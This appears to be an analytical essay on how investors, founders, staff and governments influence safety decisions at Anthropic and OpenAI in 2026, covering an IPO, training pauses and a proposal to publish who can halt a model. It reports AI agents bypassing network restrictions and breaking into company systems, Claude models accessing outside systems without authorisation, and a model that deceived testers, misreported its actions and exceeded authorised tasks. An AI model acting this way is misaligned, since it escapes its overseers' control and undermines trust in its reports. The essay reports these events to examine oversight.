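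Anthropic still held to its two limits when these reports appeared in early March. Its founders were preparing for a listing that would make each of them billions of dollars, so their own shares do not explain the founders' decision to keep the limits. OpenAI signed a classified deal with the Pentagon that week and said it had kept the same limits, so military customers had an alternative. Investors with more formal power over Anthropic's board might have changed the outcome.

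### What Anthropic tells its shareholders

In September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Anthropic was more guarded in its prospectus a month later. As thezvi reads it, the filing commits the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access inside the lab, which is one part of the essay's plan, but makes any slowdown depend on the rest of the industry. He also thinks Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety to sound like a normal company.

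Anthropic's prospectus warns buyers that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks and that the company's safeguards might prove inadequate. It also leaves the company a lot of room to decide how to measure its public benefit, according to experts quoted in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. One of them, the law professor Stavros Gadinis, gave the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could refuse such an offer. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly."

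When Amodei opened trading on 19 November, he made a broader promise that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe," according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). If thezvi has read the prospectus correctly, this promise is compatible with it only if pacing means finishing the safety work on each model, not slowing the company's overall progress.

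Amodei told CNBC that AI's help with research was like being able to drive at 200 miles per hour after driving at 60, and that Anthropic had chosen to drive at perhaps 90, so by his account the company is still speeding up. Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, recently found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders can measure this pace to some extent, but not the faster pace that Anthropic says it has given up.

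It is not clear that investors have punished Anthropic for promising to put humanity first. The company lost about $109 billion of market value on its second day of trading, and its shares fell below their $83 offer price within days. But the explanations in Hindustan Times' *The blame game has begun over Anthropic’s turbulent trading debut* include fund managers' anger at getting no shares, an opening price that bankers may have set too high, and employees selling their stock. The whole market was also falling. A few weeks of trading also don't show much about how shareholders would react if Anthropic held back a finished model for three months. Legal experts told NPR in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that such a delay could hurt the share price and that this might affect the company's judgment.

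### The pauses of 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues say engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had accessed real organisations' systems without authorisation.

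OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks part of the training that prepares its newest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported that OpenAI again paused training of some of its most capable models in September while it strengthened its safeguards.

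OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and build into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was "a trade-off" in anything to do with safety.

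OpenAI shelved the model while it was seeking tens of billions of dollars from private investors. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that labs dependent on outside capital can never slow down. If that were true, OpenAI would have released the model, or at least delayed the announcement until it had the money. The decision is weaker evidence against the ordinary version, because the model's faults would have bothered paying customers, who do not want software that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI could also keep selling the earlier model.

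The pauses have a similar limitation, because an investor who cared only about money might also have supported them. They lasted weeks and followed break-ins that could lead to lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. Neither company has published what the pauses cost. The two cases also don't show how a lab would treat a model that worked perfectly for its customers but could help a few of them do great harm.

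OpenAI reportedly lowered its fundraising target in October. Investors might have offered less because they disliked its caution, were alarmed by the break-ins, or had become wary of AI companies that lose money. The public evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, Anthropic's successful IPO put more pressure on OpenAI to list quickly. A company preparing to list has reasons to release impressive products and to avoid another public failure.

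### Staff who pressed for caution

In 2026, OpenAI's staff had more visible success than its investors in changing the company's position on safety, though mostly on political matters. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group that opposes much AI regulation. One employee told Transformer that staff raised concerns about the group and confronted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, at a tense meeting in May (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). On 1 June, OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the group.

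Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a group that supports candidates who favour stricter safety rules, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Its rival, Leading the Future, had announced more than $100 million in backing. The employees' donation was far smaller, but it showed executives that some researchers felt strongly enough to spend their own money opposing the company's president.

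At the end of September, Brockman cancelled plans to give the group another $25 million. Semafor published internal messages about the dispute in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). Staff had warned that the group was damaging OpenAI's reputation and might drive researchers to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026). Competition for researchers can therefore make a lab more cautious, even while it hurries to compete for customers.

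*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports an OpenAI investor's view that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. This is only one investor's opinion, but it suggests that investors do not always press for speed. Employees also told Curi that they had helped persuade OpenAI to work with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI attributes its policy positions to what it sees in its own technology, and people close to the AI companies told Curi that executives were also responding to a public backlash.

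Staff who press for caution often own shares, so their financial interests do not fully determine what they want. NPR reported that 5,300 Anthropic employees together hold about $232 billion of equity, an average of about $44 million each if that excludes the founders. Employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. An employee who has sold $4 million of shares can afford to resign over a safety dispute, but would still gain if their remaining shares rose.

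People who speak out are a self-selected sample. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the two labs of "gambling with our lives." Several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. More than 1,000 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a petition to slow down development, but employees who wanted to go faster may have had no reason to sign anything.

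On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team for allegedly mishandling sensitive information and said they had broken the "deep level of trust" that keeping its systems safe required. The three had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they published a letter answering the allegations and that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. The company may have had good grounds, since safety staff work with information that could help an attacker, but even a justified dismissal could make other employees more reluctant to challenge executives.

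### Who can see, and who can be removed

Investors, founders, trustees, staff and governments can each hold a lab's leaders to account, but they see different things and have different reasons to act.

| Group | What it can see | What it gains | Who can remove it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors | Published accounts and incidents; large partners also see some sales and technical information | Profit, with losses limited to their stake | Nobody can make shareholders sell, but a private lab can turn down their next investment |
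| Anthropic's founders | Almost everything | Wealth, reputation and progress on the mission | The board can dismiss them as executives, but they may still keep their votes |
| Anthropic's trustees | Mainly what the company shows them | No shares; reputation and the mission | The other trustees, by not re-electing them |
| Staff | Tests and incidents in their own work | Pay, shares and the mission | Executives |
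| Government | What the law requires labs to report, and what it can demand | Public safety, but also votes, economic growth and military power | Voters, with courts limiting what it can do |

Staff often learn of a danger first, but the executives they might criticise can fire them. Being hard to replace protects them, but it protects a famous researcher with several job offers better than a safety tester whose skills are less in demand at rival labs.

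The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have the least to gain from growth and depend on others for information. They may also have to consider whether founders and shareholders would dissolve the Trust. NPR reports that this would require the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. If so, any one founder could stop investors from abolishing it. The law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model.

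A government can demand information from a lab and forbid a release without owning any shares, but it may not use that power to protect public safety. In the Pentagon dispute, the US government pressed for fewer restrictions and threatened Anthropic's sales when the company refused. Voters who disapproved could not remove the government for years. A lab that depended on the government for much of its revenue might be as vulnerable to pressure as one that depended on a single investor.

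Founders with enough votes can resist both investors and the government, as Anthropic's founders did. But those votes would also make it very hard to stop the founders if they became reckless.

### Publishing who can stop a system

The people who can detect a danger often lack the authority to stop a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore proposed in October 2026 that labs publish who has that authority. Each lab would answer three questions:

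- Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who answers for the decision to go ahead?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI systems build new ones faster than people can check them?

A complete answer would include a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that others can measure, and a stop that the lab has used or tested in front of independent observers. A lab that had never stopped anything would have to say so. The researchers think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, because a successful early challenge can make a stop unnecessary.

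OpenAI could already name its chief executive and its safety committee, and cite the two delays the committee requested. Anthropic would have to specify who has the final say on a dangerous model, which Stokel-Walker found unclear from its prospectus.

The proposal would not require any lab to slow down or reveal technical secrets, so investors would have little reason to oppose it, but it might also change little. The researchers acknowledge that naming someone is "decoration" if the record of a decision can have no consequences. They want contracts, and eventually laws, to give outsiders the power to stop a system, but they present publication as a step one lab could take alone.

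Publication would make some kinds of investor influence easier to detect. If a lab moved the power to halt a release from a safety committee to its head of sales just before a funding round, outsiders could see the change and ask why. Private persuasion would be harder to detect. The proposed record covers who supplied evidence, who objected, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. A phone call from a cloud company's chief executive might not appear there, so a lab would also need to record its contacts with investors and commercial partners about the decision.

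Naming the decision-maker would also let investors know whom to pressure. The researchers would keep the names of internal critics confidential and give the full record to an outside supervisor. This should protect a junior employee who objects, but it would do less to protect a chief executive who needs to raise the next $10 billion. For GPT-6.1 Astra, such a record could have shown whether anyone at OpenAI argued for an October release, what reasons they gave, and who overruled them.
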